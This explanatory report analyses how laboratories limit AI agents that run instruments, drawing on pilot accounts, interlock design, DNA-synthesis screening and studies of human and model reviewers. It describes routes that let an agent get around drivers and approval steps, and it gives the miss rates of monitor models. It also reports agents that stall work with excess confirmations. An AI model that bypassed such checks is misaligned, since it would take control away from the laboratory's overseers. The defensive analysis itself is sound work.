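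The trapped-ion and sputtering systems give an agent authority in two different ways. A token approves one command with its exact contents, while a tier approves a class of operations in advance.

On the sputtering system, the tool that starts a recipe also accepts new parameter values. After a person has read a recipe and judged it safe, the agent could start it with different values, unless the interlocks blocked them. A Recipe key would allow this because, like write permission in OPC UA, it covers every value. A token issued for the original recipe and values would not cover the altered run.

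Tokens that depend on simulation need a good simulator, however, which can be hard to build. Penkov and colleagues' emulator read the same configuration file as their real machine, so it had the same swapped gas labels and would have approved a recipe that opened the wrong valve. It also treated one valve differently from the real controller. A note based on the emulator's behaviour went into the agent's instructions, and after one run the real valve stayed nearly closed until Penkov released it by hand.

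The emulator is also slow. It took 1 hour and 24 minutes to reach the 24th of 30 layer pairs, roughly as long as the real process takes, so checking every recipe this way would nearly double the time needed to make a mirror. Ion trap scripts are much better suited to this kind of check because their pulses are short and the filter needs only a list of them.

Tiers take less work to build and are easier to verify than a simulator of a whole experiment. Comparing a key's tier with the tier that a command requires takes a few lines of code. A laboratory can test that code completely, as Anderson's panel required of a reference monitor, but nobody could test a simulator so thoroughly. Tiers also still work when the laboratory buys a new device, provided someone assigns the device's commands to the right tier.

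A laboratory can both enforce limits on an instrument and simulate an agent's commands before running them. How useful each is depends partly on how much one call can do. For the heating block, a key without access to the limits and a 42 °C maximum in the driver would provide most of the protection, since each call sets one temperature and there is little to simulate. Simulation is more likely to be worth the effort if the agent writes scripts that set hundreds of values on several devices. The driver should still keep its maximum, because it also applies to branches that the simulation didn't run.

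## Reports from laboratories that let agents run equipment

Before Anthropic opened the preview of MHS in August 2026, a handful of laboratories and manufacturers tried the standard on their own equipment. Their pilots resemble everyday laboratory work more than the tests of permission systems do, because the partners mainly wanted a protein measurement or a stable laser. As a result, they reported much more about their results than about the limits on the agent. Anthropic chose the partners and published their accounts as part of a product announcement, where readers would normally expect few failures, but several partners did describe failures.

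### Six faults at Carnegie Mellon

Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University used an agent to dilute a substance in steps and measure the response at each concentration. The agent coordinated a liquid handler, a robotic arm, cameras and a plate reader, which measures samples in a tray of small wells. Digital Trends' *Anthropic previews new standard to streamline AI-to-machine connections* identifies the model as Claude Opus 4.8.

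The team also deliberately created six faults. According to *Model Hardware Standard*, a summary of the partners' accounts by the IT firm noze, the setup blocked all six before any device moved. The right-hand column lists the information a program would need to detect each fault.

| Fault | Information needed |
|---|---|
| Missing plate | A camera image or a plate sensor |
| Rotated plate | A camera image or a sensor that registers orientation |
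| Busy reader | The reader's status |
| Disconnected camera | The lack of a reply from the camera |
| Unreachable device | The lack of a reply from the device |
| Active emergency stop | The stop signal |

None of the three accounts identifies the program that did the blocking. noze credits the limits in the driver, Digital Trends credits MHS as a whole, and *Who Gave the AI Control of the Laboratory?*, an essay on the elmerdata.ai blog, credits "the system". It could have been a driver, the team's code for coordinating the instruments, or the agent itself. A driver for the arm could easily check for an emergency stop, but it would need information from another device to detect a rotated plate.

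The answer matters because if the agent looked at a camera image and decided to stop, the test would be evidence of a careful model and not of an instrument-level permission. The team could find out by removing a plate and sending the same command from a simple script instead of the agent. If the equipment still refused, the check would be outside the agent.

Blocking all six faults would be only weak evidence that a driver is reliable. If the trials are independent, a driver that blocks 61% of faults would still block all six about 5% of the time. The one-sided 95% lower bound on the driver's success rate would therefore be about 61%. Raising that bound to 99% would take 299 successes in a row.

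The calculation also treats the six faults as a random sample of those the laboratory will encounter, but the team chose them. A fixed check for a missing plate will probably work nearly every time or not at all, so the team would learn little about other faults by repeating the same six tests. For example, they did not test a plate in the right position with the wrong samples in it.

All six faults were equipment conditions in which almost any command would be wrong, rather than misread instructions, so the team was testing something like an interlock. An agent could set a heating block to 98 °C instead of 98 °F with the plate in place and every device connected, and all six checks would pass.

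### Permission to repeat an experiment

The Carnegie Mellon agent then ran the dilution with a coloured dye in place of a drug. The readings saturated at high concentrations, so the curve fitted the data poorly. The agent discarded the plate, lowered the highest concentration from 200 to 100 micrograms per millilitre and repeated the experiment on a fresh plate. It did all this without human input, as the team had intended.

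*Who Gave the AI Control of the Laboratory?* distinguishes three permissions here: to judge whether a result is good enough, to use up another plate, and to change the experiment. The agent had all three, but the published account does not describe how the team set limits on them. Discarding a plate of dye costs little, but with irreplaceable patient samples, the laboratory might want the agent to judge the curve and then wait for a person to approve the next step.

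At the University of Washington, Zihao Song's agent had less freedom. It monitored a reaction that copies DNA and asked the researcher whether to stop. If the researcher agreed, it halted the reaction and cooled the samples to 4 °C. Both laboratories used MHS, so adopting the standard does not determine how much an agent may decide. A laboratory could enforce that limit itself, for example by programming the liquid handler's driver to block a second plate from starting without approval.

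### Bubbles at Genentech

The biotechnology company Genentech used an agent to automate a common measurement of protein concentration. One task was to find good pipetting speeds for water and for a solution of the protein bovine serum albumin. The agent chose about 140 microlitres per second for water and 10 for the protein solution, and Genentech's automation experts considered both reasonable. The agent also recovered without help when the robot failed to pick up a pipette tip.

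The agent did much worse with bubbles, which form easily in viscous liquids and can distort the volume, the level sensor's readings and the final measurement. After a bubble error, the agent retried in the same well with different settings, which stirred the liquid and made more bubbles. Researchers had to explain that the problem was physical and advise the agent to move to a clean well and mix less, which it did for the rest of the run.

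A simple range check would accept such retries, because the driver's maximum speed has to allow 140 microlitres per second for water, 14 times the speed the agent chose for the protein solution. Even a separate maximum for each liquid would not help if the agent retried at a permitted speed, because the harm came from disturbing the same liquid again.

A rule that takes earlier events into account could prevent this. After a bubble error, the driver could refuse to mix or draw from that well until a person clears it. A monitor can enforce such a rule, but someone has to know about the bubbles in advance. The rule should apply only to certain errors, because a general ban on retries might have stopped the agent from recovering after a failed tip pickup. According to Mint's *Anthropic’s new AI system lets lab machines talk to each other*, Cristian Ponce, who runs the laboratory automation company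 Tetsuwan Scientific, told *Nature* that pipetting robots need specific instructions on viscosity, speed and position.

Genentech turned the lesson into skills, which are stored procedures that an agent can load for later work. If a skill contains only written advice, the agent still has to recognise a bubble error and apply the advice correctly. A rule in the driver would also cover an agent that had never loaded the skill.

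### Idle nights at QuEra

QuEra builds quantum computers that use lasers to control atoms. Each laser must stay locked to an exact frequency, but a disturbance can push it to a different frequency where it is stable and appears locked. An expert needs 5 to 10 minutes to correct this. According to noze, QuEra's earlier recovery script, which four specialists wrote by hand, worked only 58% of the time.

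The company then gave the problem to Claude on a test system with about $700,000 of equipment. Separate instances of the model proposed a change, wrote it into a script, ran the script on the live laser and read the log to decide what to try next. They repeated this cycle hundreds of times, often overnight.

Claude often stopped to ask for confirmation before actions it considered even slightly risky. Nobody was there to answer at night, so some experiments stayed paused until morning. QuEra's team accepted the delay and preferred an overly cautious agent to one that was not cautious enough.

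This seems a sensible preference for a laser, but the pauses do not show that the agent would stop before every harmful command. It stopped when it noticed a risk, and an agent that has misread "98" as Celsius may see no risk in heating a sample to 98 °C. Idle nights also give a laboratory a reason to approve requests automatically, much as the heater at Bayer gave operators a reason to bypass the interlock.

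If the driver rejects every setting that could damage the laser, the team can reasonably let the agent try the remaining settings without approval. QuEra's *Holding the Light* (2026) states that MHS enforces bounds, interlocks and emergency stops at the hardware interface, independently of the model. Virginie Ruetten, at the Janelia Research Campus, reports that device limits stop an agent from bleaching a sample with too much laser power. Neither account gives the number of commands that the limits blocked.

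QuEra also had the agent adjust 12 settings that affect how steadily the laser holds its frequency. The agent tried about 12,500 combinations, and the system detected and reversed every one that lost the lock. No combination pushed the laser to a wrong frequency. Reversing a bad setting works well when a mistake wastes a few seconds of laser time, but it would not work for cells, which do not recover when the block cools down again.

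In its press release, QuEra (2026) states that engineers reviewed every step. They must have reviewed the unattended overnight cycles afterwards. Such a review could improve the next version of the script but could not stop a bad command during the night, when the equipment depended on its own limits and the agent's caution.

### What the partners' reports leave out

QuEra's comparison of the old and new recovery scripts is useful evidence about recovery, but it does not measure what the limits contributed, because QuEra did not report a trial of the same agent without them. The other pilots also lack this comparison. An agent that caused no damage may have sent no dangerous commands, or it may have sent several that the driver refused.

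A laboratory could measure the difference safely with dummy samples and inexpensive equipment. It would set the driver to record commands that exceed the limits instead of blocking them, then have experts count how many would have done harm and how many were legitimate. It would be wise to keep the hard-wired protections on during the trial.

The published accounts also disagree on some details. According to *Who Gave the AI Control of the Laboratory?*, Anthropic's announcement describes an agent at Tetsuwan that found bubbles in a reagent, located a centrifuge on the network and sent it commands. In Tetsuwan's own account, the system asked a person to carry the plate to the centrifuge and back. The two versions could describe the same event, but they give different impressions of how much the agent did without help. According to Anthropic's announcement, QuEra's specialists spent several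 months on their first script, while QuEra says they spent two to three weeks.

These differences are not evidence of bad faith, and Genentech and QuEra were candid about what went wrong. But readers can't calculate a failure rate from a few published failures. They would need the results of every trial, including those the partners excluded, and the number of times a person intervened. *Who Gave the AI Control of the Laboratory?* also calls for separate results on rejected commands, conflicting actions, out-of-date readings and revoked access. A laboratory that reports only completed experiments could hide a serious weakness in how its system handles any of these.

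### Replacing the agent with a reviewed script

Claude wrote QuEra's recovery program, but the finished program reads the instruments and follows fixed rules without using a language model. QuEra tested it 100 times on each of seven types of disturbance, and it restored the correct frequency in 695 of 700 trials (99.3%).

If the trials were independent, the one-sided 95% lower bound on the success rate would be about 98.5%. They may not have been, because the five misses had the same cause, a condition of the test equipment. The program correctly reported all five failures. The laser also lost its frequency 43 times without anyone disturbing it on purpose, and recovered automatically every time. These cases are fewer, but nobody chose them, so they are a better sample of what happens in that laboratory.

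Other laboratories could use the same safeguard. An agent writes a script for a task, people review and test it, and the laboratory runs the approved version without the agent. The script follows the same rules each time, whereas a model may interpret the same sentence differently on different days. The agent can still misunderstand the task when it writes the script, but people can find the mistake there before the experiment.

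A reviewer might notice that a script for living cells sets the heating block to 98 °C. The laboratory could also run the script first with plain water and an independent thermometer. Either check would probably catch the error and would not need repeating for every sample.

The benefit depends on how much the agent can still change. If the agent supplies the temperature each time it starts the script, it can misread "98" each time. A script for routine cell culture should therefore have 37 °C written into it, and the agent should have no permission to edit the approved file. The control software could store a hash of the file and block any version with a different hash, much as LAP ties a token to approved settings.

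A script is harder to review when it has many decision points. QuEra's old program followed a fixed sequence, while the steps in Claude's version depend on the instrument readings. A reviewer has to consider what the script will do for each combination of readings, including rare ones. Wang and colleagues excluded scripts whose hardware operations depend on a measurement because of a similar problem. QuEra could test its program hundreds of times because a failed attempt did little harm. A laboratory with scarce samples would have to rely more on reading the code and testing it on substitutes.

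A script can also handle only the failures its author anticipated. This was true of QuEra's hand-written program, and it applies to one written by an agent, even if the agent lists more failures. When the readings match none of its rules, the script should stop safely and report a failure. Device bounds should also stay in force because a reviewer may miss an error in the script. They matter even more while the agent is developing the script on live equipment.

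This safeguard suits repeated laboratory work, such as calibration or recovery from a known fault. It is less useful when each result determines a new experiment. At QuEra, the agent still takes part in tuning the laser, and the 700 recovery trials don't measure how safely it does that.

The Advanced Photon Source, an X-ray facility near Chicago, uses a similar arrangement for its accelerator. In one early application, an agent measures the quality of the electron beam by running an existing routine. The agent chooses the configuration and starts the magnet scan, but does not write the scan's logic. Where a validated routine exists, Du and colleagues consider running it more robust than having the agent write the logic.

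### One lock for every route to an instrument

Du and colleagues' September 2026 paper covers large facilities, where an agent shares equipment with scientists, operators and many older programs. It offers expert recommendations and practical examples but no controlled comparison, so it gives no estimate of how many accidents the recommendations would prevent.

They treat the agent as a fallible operator, so they want limits on travel, speed, acceleration and exposure enforced at a level below the agent. Two further limits on their list cover commands that would individually pass a range check.

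A forbidden combination of states is one where each setting is acceptable alone but the combination is dangerous. For example, the beam could damage a detector that is in its path while the shutter is open, but either condition is safe without the other. The control layer can refuse whichever command would complete the combination.

A rate limit restricts how often a device accepts commands. An agent that misreads a position sensor might move a motor back and forth hundreds of times, with every move inside the permitted range. A limit of ten moves a minute would reduce wear and give someone more time to notice the error, though it would not correct it.

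Du and colleagues also recommend a single lock shared by all programs that can change an instrument's state. While an agent holds the lock for a scan, the system rejects or queues commands from every other program. The lock records who holds it and which equipment it covers. It expires safely if the agent crashes, and an operator can revoke it at any time.

The lock's location determines which programs it can stop. The facility's queue program refuses a new move during a scan, but that doesn't stop a program with its own EPICS connection from moving the motor. The table shows which checks apply to different routes to one motor if the facility also puts a lock in the EPICS server and a travel limit in the motor controller.

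| Route to the motor | Queue program | Lock in the EPICS server | Travel limit in the controller |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's call through the queue | Applies | Applies | Applies |
| Script that submits a job to the queue | Applies | Applies | Applies |
| Script with its own EPICS connection | Bypassed | Applies | Applies |
| Operator's direct EPICS command | Bypassed | Applies | Applies |
| Program connected directly to the controller | Bypassed | Bypassed | Applies |

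The travel limit covers every route, but it can't replace the lock. If the permitted range is 0 to 50, one program can move the motor to 10 for a measurement, and another can ruin that measurement by moving the motor to 40.

An agent may use a direct connection without meaning to avoid the check. It might write a short script because a tool is slow, or load a skill whose script opens its own connection. Du and colleagues therefore want scripts to use the same controlled interface as the agent's ordinary tools. They also recommend running agent-written code under an account with few privileges, in an environment that exposes only the files and connections the code needs. An instrument's credentials should stay in the service that operates it, so the agent cannot use them elsewhere.

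Carnegie Mellon's equipment shows how easily extra routes to an instrument can arise. noze reports that the robotic arm's scheduler watches a folder and runs the job files that appear there. The liquid handler accepts commands through a Windows scripting interface, and the plate reader has only an on-screen control panel. An MHS driver can check only the commands that pass through it, so unless the laboratory restricts access to the folder, an agent with command-line access to the computer might be able to move the arm by saving a job file there. The laboratory would have to close off that route separately or put the check in the scheduler.

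Human approval can have the same gap. The facility's shared tool server, BAIT MCP, moves a device as soon as it receives a valid command and relies on the agent's harness to request human approval first. Du and colleagues chose this design so that each tool server would not have its own approval rules. If a beamline connects a new harness that never requests approval, the agent can move equipment without review. The queue would still block moves during a scan, but at other times the agent could move a motor anywhere within its limits.

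## Harm that permitted commands can still cause

A facility could send every command through the same lock and limits and still have an accident. Two devices may create a danger together when each carries out a permitted command, or a person may use ordinary settings to make something harmful. Preventing either requires information that a limit on one device doesn't use, such as the state of other equipment or the purpose of the work.

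### Two safe settings and one sealed vessel

Suppose a laboratory has a small steel vessel with a heater and a vent valve. The heater may go up to 200 °C because staff use it to dry powders with the vent open. The agent may open or close the vent at any time. The vessel can withstand an absolute pressure of 3 bar, about three times atmospheric pressure.

The agent closes the vent at 20 °C, with air and some water inside, and sets the heater to 150 °C. The trapped air cannot expand, so its pressure rises in proportion to its absolute temperature:

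1.01 bar × 423 K / 293 K ≈ 1.46 bar

The water evaporates until its vapour reaches saturation pressure, about 4.76 bar at 150 °C. Air and vapour together exert about 6.2 bar, more than twice what the vessel can withstand. About 2.5 grams of water per litre of vessel is enough to produce this pressure. The heater's driver accepts the command because 150 °C is below the 200 °C limit, and the valve's driver has no number to check.

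The laboratory can prevent this with a joint interlock, a rule that covers both devices. The rule could allow a command only if the resulting state meets at least one of two conditions:

- A sensor confirms that the vent is open.
- The heater's set temperature and the measured temperature are both 100 °C or lower.

At 100 °C the sealed vessel would reach about 2.3 bar, which leaves some margin.

The rule has to cover valve commands as well as heater commands. Otherwise the agent could heat the vessel with the vent open and then close the vent while water is still inside. The rule has to check both the measured temperature and the temperature setting, because a cold vessel set to 150 °C will soon be hot, and a hot vessel stays hot for a while after the agent lowers the setting. If the vent's sensor fails, the rule should treat the vent as closed.

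Commands can also cause harm by arriving at the same moment, even if each driver checks the other device's state before it acts. If "heat to 150" and "close the vent" arrive together, the heater's driver reads that the vent is open, the valve's driver reads that the heater is cold, and both accept. One program therefore has to check and carry out the commands for both devices, one at a time. Under LAP, the Lab Coordinator would do this.

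A pressure sensor that cuts the heater's power at 2.5 bar would be a good second protection. It would work even if nobody had thought about water, and it would also respond to a reaction that gives off gas. A mechanical relief valve is another option, and it needs no software.

### How the number of combinations grows

With n devices there are n(n − 1)/2 pairs that might be dangerous together. The last row of the table uses 28 devices, the number at the A-Lab in Berkeley. The last column assumes that each device has only two states, such as open and closed.

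| Devices | Pairs | Groups of three | Joint states |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 0 | 4 |
| 5 | 10 | 10 | 32 |
| 10 | 45 | 120 | 1,024 |
| 28 | 378 | 3,276 | 268,435,456 |

An engineer who spent ten minutes on each of the 378 pairs would finish the review in 63 hours, which is feasible. Even if each device had only two states, a program that checked one joint state per second would need about eight and a half years to check them all, and real devices have far more states than that.

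Most of these combinations are harmless because the devices have no effect on each other. Engineers can shorten the list by looking for things that devices share, such as a vessel, a gas line or a space that two arms can both reach. A robot arm that carries samples makes this harder. One machine might seal a vial of water, and the arm might later put the vial in an oven across the room. The two machines share only the vial, so a rule against this has to depend on the vial's history.

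A conventional automated laboratory runs a fixed set of procedures, so engineers only have to check the combinations that occur in them. An agent can write a new procedure every day, so it may produce a combination that nobody has checked.

### Misuse with ordinary settings

Engineers can write a rule against overpressurizing a vessel because doing so is dangerous in every experiment. Deliberate misuse is harder to define by settings. A liquid handler receives volumes, positions and temperatures, and the same values can appear in a harmless procedure and a harmful one. Its only information about what is in the tubes is the labels that someone typed in. Lowering the maximum volume or temperature would block mostly ordinary research.

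DNA synthesizers are a better place for a check, because the machine has to receive the sequence it will make. Most customers order synthetic DNA from companies that screen both the buyer and the sequence. The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI, 2023) warned that benchtop machines would soon let users make more of it in their own laboratories. ASPR's *Synthetic Nucleic Acid Screening* explains that US guidance at the time only recommended that manufacturers of these machines check for sequences of concern before synthesis. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank, wanted the law to require its proposed check against a database. IFP's *Securing Benchtop DNA Synthesizers* argues that cryptography makes central screening possible even for machines without a network connection.

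*Towards Hardware-Governed Benchtop DNA Synthesizers* (Srimokla and Petrie, 2026) contains the fullest proposal for building such controls into the machine. Its preliminary design has three layers. The first screens each sequence against a database of hazards. In the second, the machine sends proof of the screening to a regulator and will not run without a fresh signature for that job. A separate processor then confirms that the machine is about to make the sequence the regulator approved. The third layer uses sensors to check that the physical process matches the approved job.

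The signature works much like LAP's authorization token, except that the approver is outside the laboratory, so neither a hurried colleague nor an agent that has misunderstood its instructions can grant it. It protects the public but not the experiment, because a request for the wrong harmless sequence will pass the screening.

Srimokla and Petrie intend their design to stop skilled hobbyists and small teams. They accept that a state could probably defeat it and that it does nothing to stop someone who builds a synthesizer from scratch. Someone with a stolen signing key could authorize anything, so they suggest requiring signatures from several regulators. They admit that current screening tools have weaknesses, including with AI-designed sequences.

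The United States has since adopted part of this idea. On 5 November 2026, the White House issued a policy requiring benchtop synthesizers to refuse any job that a verified screener has not authorized. According to NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*, the policy takes full effect in October 2027 and permits limited offline use under verified conditions. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) will set the screening standards and test the screeners. The previous system relied mainly on suppliers to vouch for themselves, according to CITI Program's *National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*.

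The policy applies only to buyers with federal life sciences funding, so a private company can still buy a machine without these controls. It also leaves out machines already in use, a concern Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins raises in *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), a Chinese report on coverage in *Science*. The policy encourages manufacturers to buy back or exchange old machines but doesn't require them to. Two bills in Congress could extend the rules to everyone. In June 2026 the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI signed FAI's open letter, *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026).

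### Agents that combine biological tools

Checks on a single machine also miss a purpose that becomes clear only over many steps. The Frontier Model Forum, an association of companies that develop advanced AI, considers this problem in its brief *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools*. The brief is mainly about software for designing and analysing biological material, but it also covers agents that plan experiments and use automated laboratories.

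The Forum describes two kinds of risk. Agents could help people without specialist training use tools that now require it, and they could help experts design more dangerous things than they could otherwise. It expects some of these risks to appear only when agents and tools work together, so testing a model and a tool separately could miss them.

The Frontier Model Forum, citing work by the research institute RAND, warns that agents may ignore, bypass or disable safeguards inside individual tools. This warning applies more to safeguards in software that the agent can edit or replace than to a check in a locked machine. But a laboratory can't rely on the locked machine alone, because the agent may be able to do the same work on another machine.

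For riskier work, the Frontier Model Forum suggests restricted access, extra authorization, logging and human review. It also suggests that developers monitor sequences of tool calls, since a single request may reveal very little. DNA synthesis screening would be a later barrier if these failed. These are preliminary suggestions from an industry body, and its brief gives no measurements of how well they work together.

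### How well people review commands

Unlike a range check, a person reviewing a command can consider its purpose. The best recent figures on how carefully people review commands come from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, which can ask the user for approval before running a command.

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported in March 2026 that users accepted 93% of these requests. By August the figure was 97%, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). A high approval rate doesn't prove that people are careless, because if one command in a thousand is harmful, a perfect reviewer will approve 99.9% of commands.

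The August report describes a more informative experiment, in which a research firm hired 1,053 testers for a coding study without telling them which behaviour it was measuring. During each session, the text of one permission request changed to a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

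The decline is good evidence of approval fatigue, in which people stop reading requests after approving many of them. But fatigue explains only part of the failure, because about 83% of testers approved the dangerous command even early in a session. If a laboratory only asked for approval less often, people might still review the requests poorly.

People may be more careful in a laboratory than the testers were. The testers were not working on their own projects and had little to lose, whereas a physicist who approves a laser command may be standing next to the laser. Anthropic also published the study to support making its automated alternative the default, so an independent replication would be valuable.

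What people are asked to approve seems to matter. Claude Code users rejected 39% of the plans that the agent proposed, compared with 3% of individual commands. Some of those rejections must have been about taste rather than danger, but they suggest that people do read plans. A laboratory could ask for approval once, before the experiment, in terms that a scientist would notice. "Heat living cells to 98 °C (208 °F)" is much harder to approve by mistake than a tool call that contains the number 98.

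### How well a second model reviews commands

Claude Code's auto mode replaces most requests for approval with a second language model that decides whether to block each command. In the version Anthropic described in March, a fast check flags suspicious commands and a slower one rechecks them. The reviewing model receives the user's messages and the agent's commands, but not the agent's explanations, so the agent can't use them to persuade it to make a bad decision.

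Two of the March tests used real commands. The system wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary tool calls, and it missed 17% of 52 dangerous actions in which an agent had gone beyond its instructions. With so few dangerous actions tested, the true miss rate could plausibly be from about 9% to 30%.

Suppose a model with the same rates reviewed 10,000 of a laboratory's instrument commands, 10 of which were harmful. It would stop about 8 of the harmful commands and wrongly block about 40 good ones. With roughly five false alarms for every real one, researchers might start to override refusals as automatically as they once approved requests.

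The reasons for the misses are more worrying for laboratories than the miss rate. In most of the cases that Anthropic examined, the model recognized the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented to it. For example, a user who asks an agent to "clean up" work hasn't necessarily agreed to let it overwrite the project's history. Similarly, a reviewer that reads "warm the sample to 98" and then sees a command for 98 °C may conclude that the user approved that temperature, even if the user meant 98 °F.

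In the August study, the reviewing model blocked 937 of 1,053 dangerous commands (89%), a much larger share than the testers did. But Machine Heart's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* reports that auto mode missed most of the risky actions in a harder test that used deliberately ambiguous scenarios, partly because some file edits never reached the reviewing model.

Using both kinds of reviewer would have added little in the August study. The testers caught only 6 of the 116 commands that the model missed, so the two together missed 110. If the testers' successes had been independent of the model's, the two would have missed about 100. The difference is modest, but it means the testers did worse on the commands that the model missed than on those it caught.

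Anthropic advises against using auto mode in place of careful human review for high-stakes systems. For an instrument, a reviewing model is probably most useful as an addition to fixed limits. It can flag unusual commands that the limits permit, and the limits still apply if it makes a mistake.

### The case for trusting the agent's judgement

The best argument for relying on the agent is that it may be the only part of the system with information about the experiment's purpose. It has read the request, the plan and the earlier results, while the driver has only the requested temperature and the maximum allowed. An agent that understands the work can choose 37 °C for the cells, but a 42 °C limit can only rule out some of the wrong temperatures.

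The sealed vessel is an even better example. If it is completely dry, heating it to 150 °C with the vent closed raises the pressure to only about 1.5 bar. This is safe, but the joint interlock blocks the command because it has no information about whether the vessel contains water. A competent agent could check the plan, confirm that the vessel is dry and go ahead. For a different vessel or liquid, the agent could repeat the calculation, but the laboratory would have to revise its rule.

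Tight limits also create work. Anthropic describes running an agent in a sandbox, a restricted environment on the computer, as safe but high-maintenance, because someone has to configure each new capability. People then look for ways around the restrictions. A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start in a mode that skips permission requests. In a laboratory, staff may bypass a limit that keeps blocking legitimate work, as the operators at Bayer did. Someone could reasonably conclude that loose limits and a good agent will prevent more harm than strict limits that people bypass.

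This is a good argument for choosing limits carefully, and sometimes for measuring a different quantity. If the pressure cut-out replaced the temperature rule, the dry experiment could run and the wet one would stop at 2.5 bar. The laboratory would get most of the benefit of the agent's knowledge without depending on it. Where no sensor can measure the harm, as with the bubbles at Genentech that the agent mistook for a software fault, the laboratory has to depend on somebody's judgement.

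The argument is weaker when the agent is wrong about the purpose. In the 98 °C example, the agent could see the whole request and misread it. It would then judge every later step, including whether to ask for help, based on the same mistake.

### How independent the two protections are

An agent's judgement and the driver's limits are worth combining because they usually fail for different reasons. The driver's numerical limits still apply if the agent misreads a sentence or loses track of an instruction. The driver may have no rule for an unusual hazard that the agent would notice. If the two fail independently, the chance that both fail is the product of their separate chances.

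The agent's judgment and the instrument's limits are probably not fully independent safeguards, even when people write all the limits. A careful agent will rarely request an extreme setting such as 500 °C, so its remaining errors will tend to look reasonable, and limits catch fewer of those. Suppose an old agent sends ten harmful commands, eight extreme and two subtle, and the limits stop the eight extreme ones. A better agent sends one extreme command and one subtle one. The limits stop only half of its harmful commands, down from 80%, but the number that get through falls from two to one.

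Limits are much less independent of the agent's mistakes when the agent helps to write them. How much less depends on the type of mistake. Suppose an agent correctly copies a maximum of 100 °C for the sealed vessel from a manual in March, and a person locks the setting. If the agent misreads a request in June, the limit still works because the June mistake didn't affect it.

A lasting misconception, by contrast, can affect both the rules an agent writes and the commands it later sends. Suppose the agent forgets about water vapour when it calculates the pressure in the vessel. It gets about 1.6 bar for air at 200 °C, concludes that sealed heating is safe and writes no joint interlock. When it plans an experiment months later, it repeats the calculation and sends the command for 150 °C. No joint interlock blocks the command, because the same mistake led the agent to omit it. In the earlier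 calculation, a shared error of this kind in half of the cases raised the number of executed harmful commands from 2 to 6.

A laboratory might ask a second model to check the limits, but both models may have learned the same wrong rule from the same texts. The laboratory can test for this by running both models on known hazards. If each model misses 10 hazards out of 100 and their errors are independent, both should miss about one of the same hazards. If they both miss eight of the same hazards, the second model adds very little, because it catches only two of the ten that the first one missed.

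A person can check the agent's limits too, but someone who only has to click "approve" may well approve a wrong number. It would be better for that person to work out the limit from the vessel's rating before seeing the agent's answer.

The agent can help by proposing extra restrictions, as long as it can never relax existing ones. Schneider's result implies that adding a monitor leaves the earlier rules in force, so a bad proposal would usually only block some useful work. The laboratory should exempt commands that bring equipment to a safe state from these added restrictions. A mistaken rule that kept the vent closed on a hot vessel could cause the accident that the joint interlock prevents.
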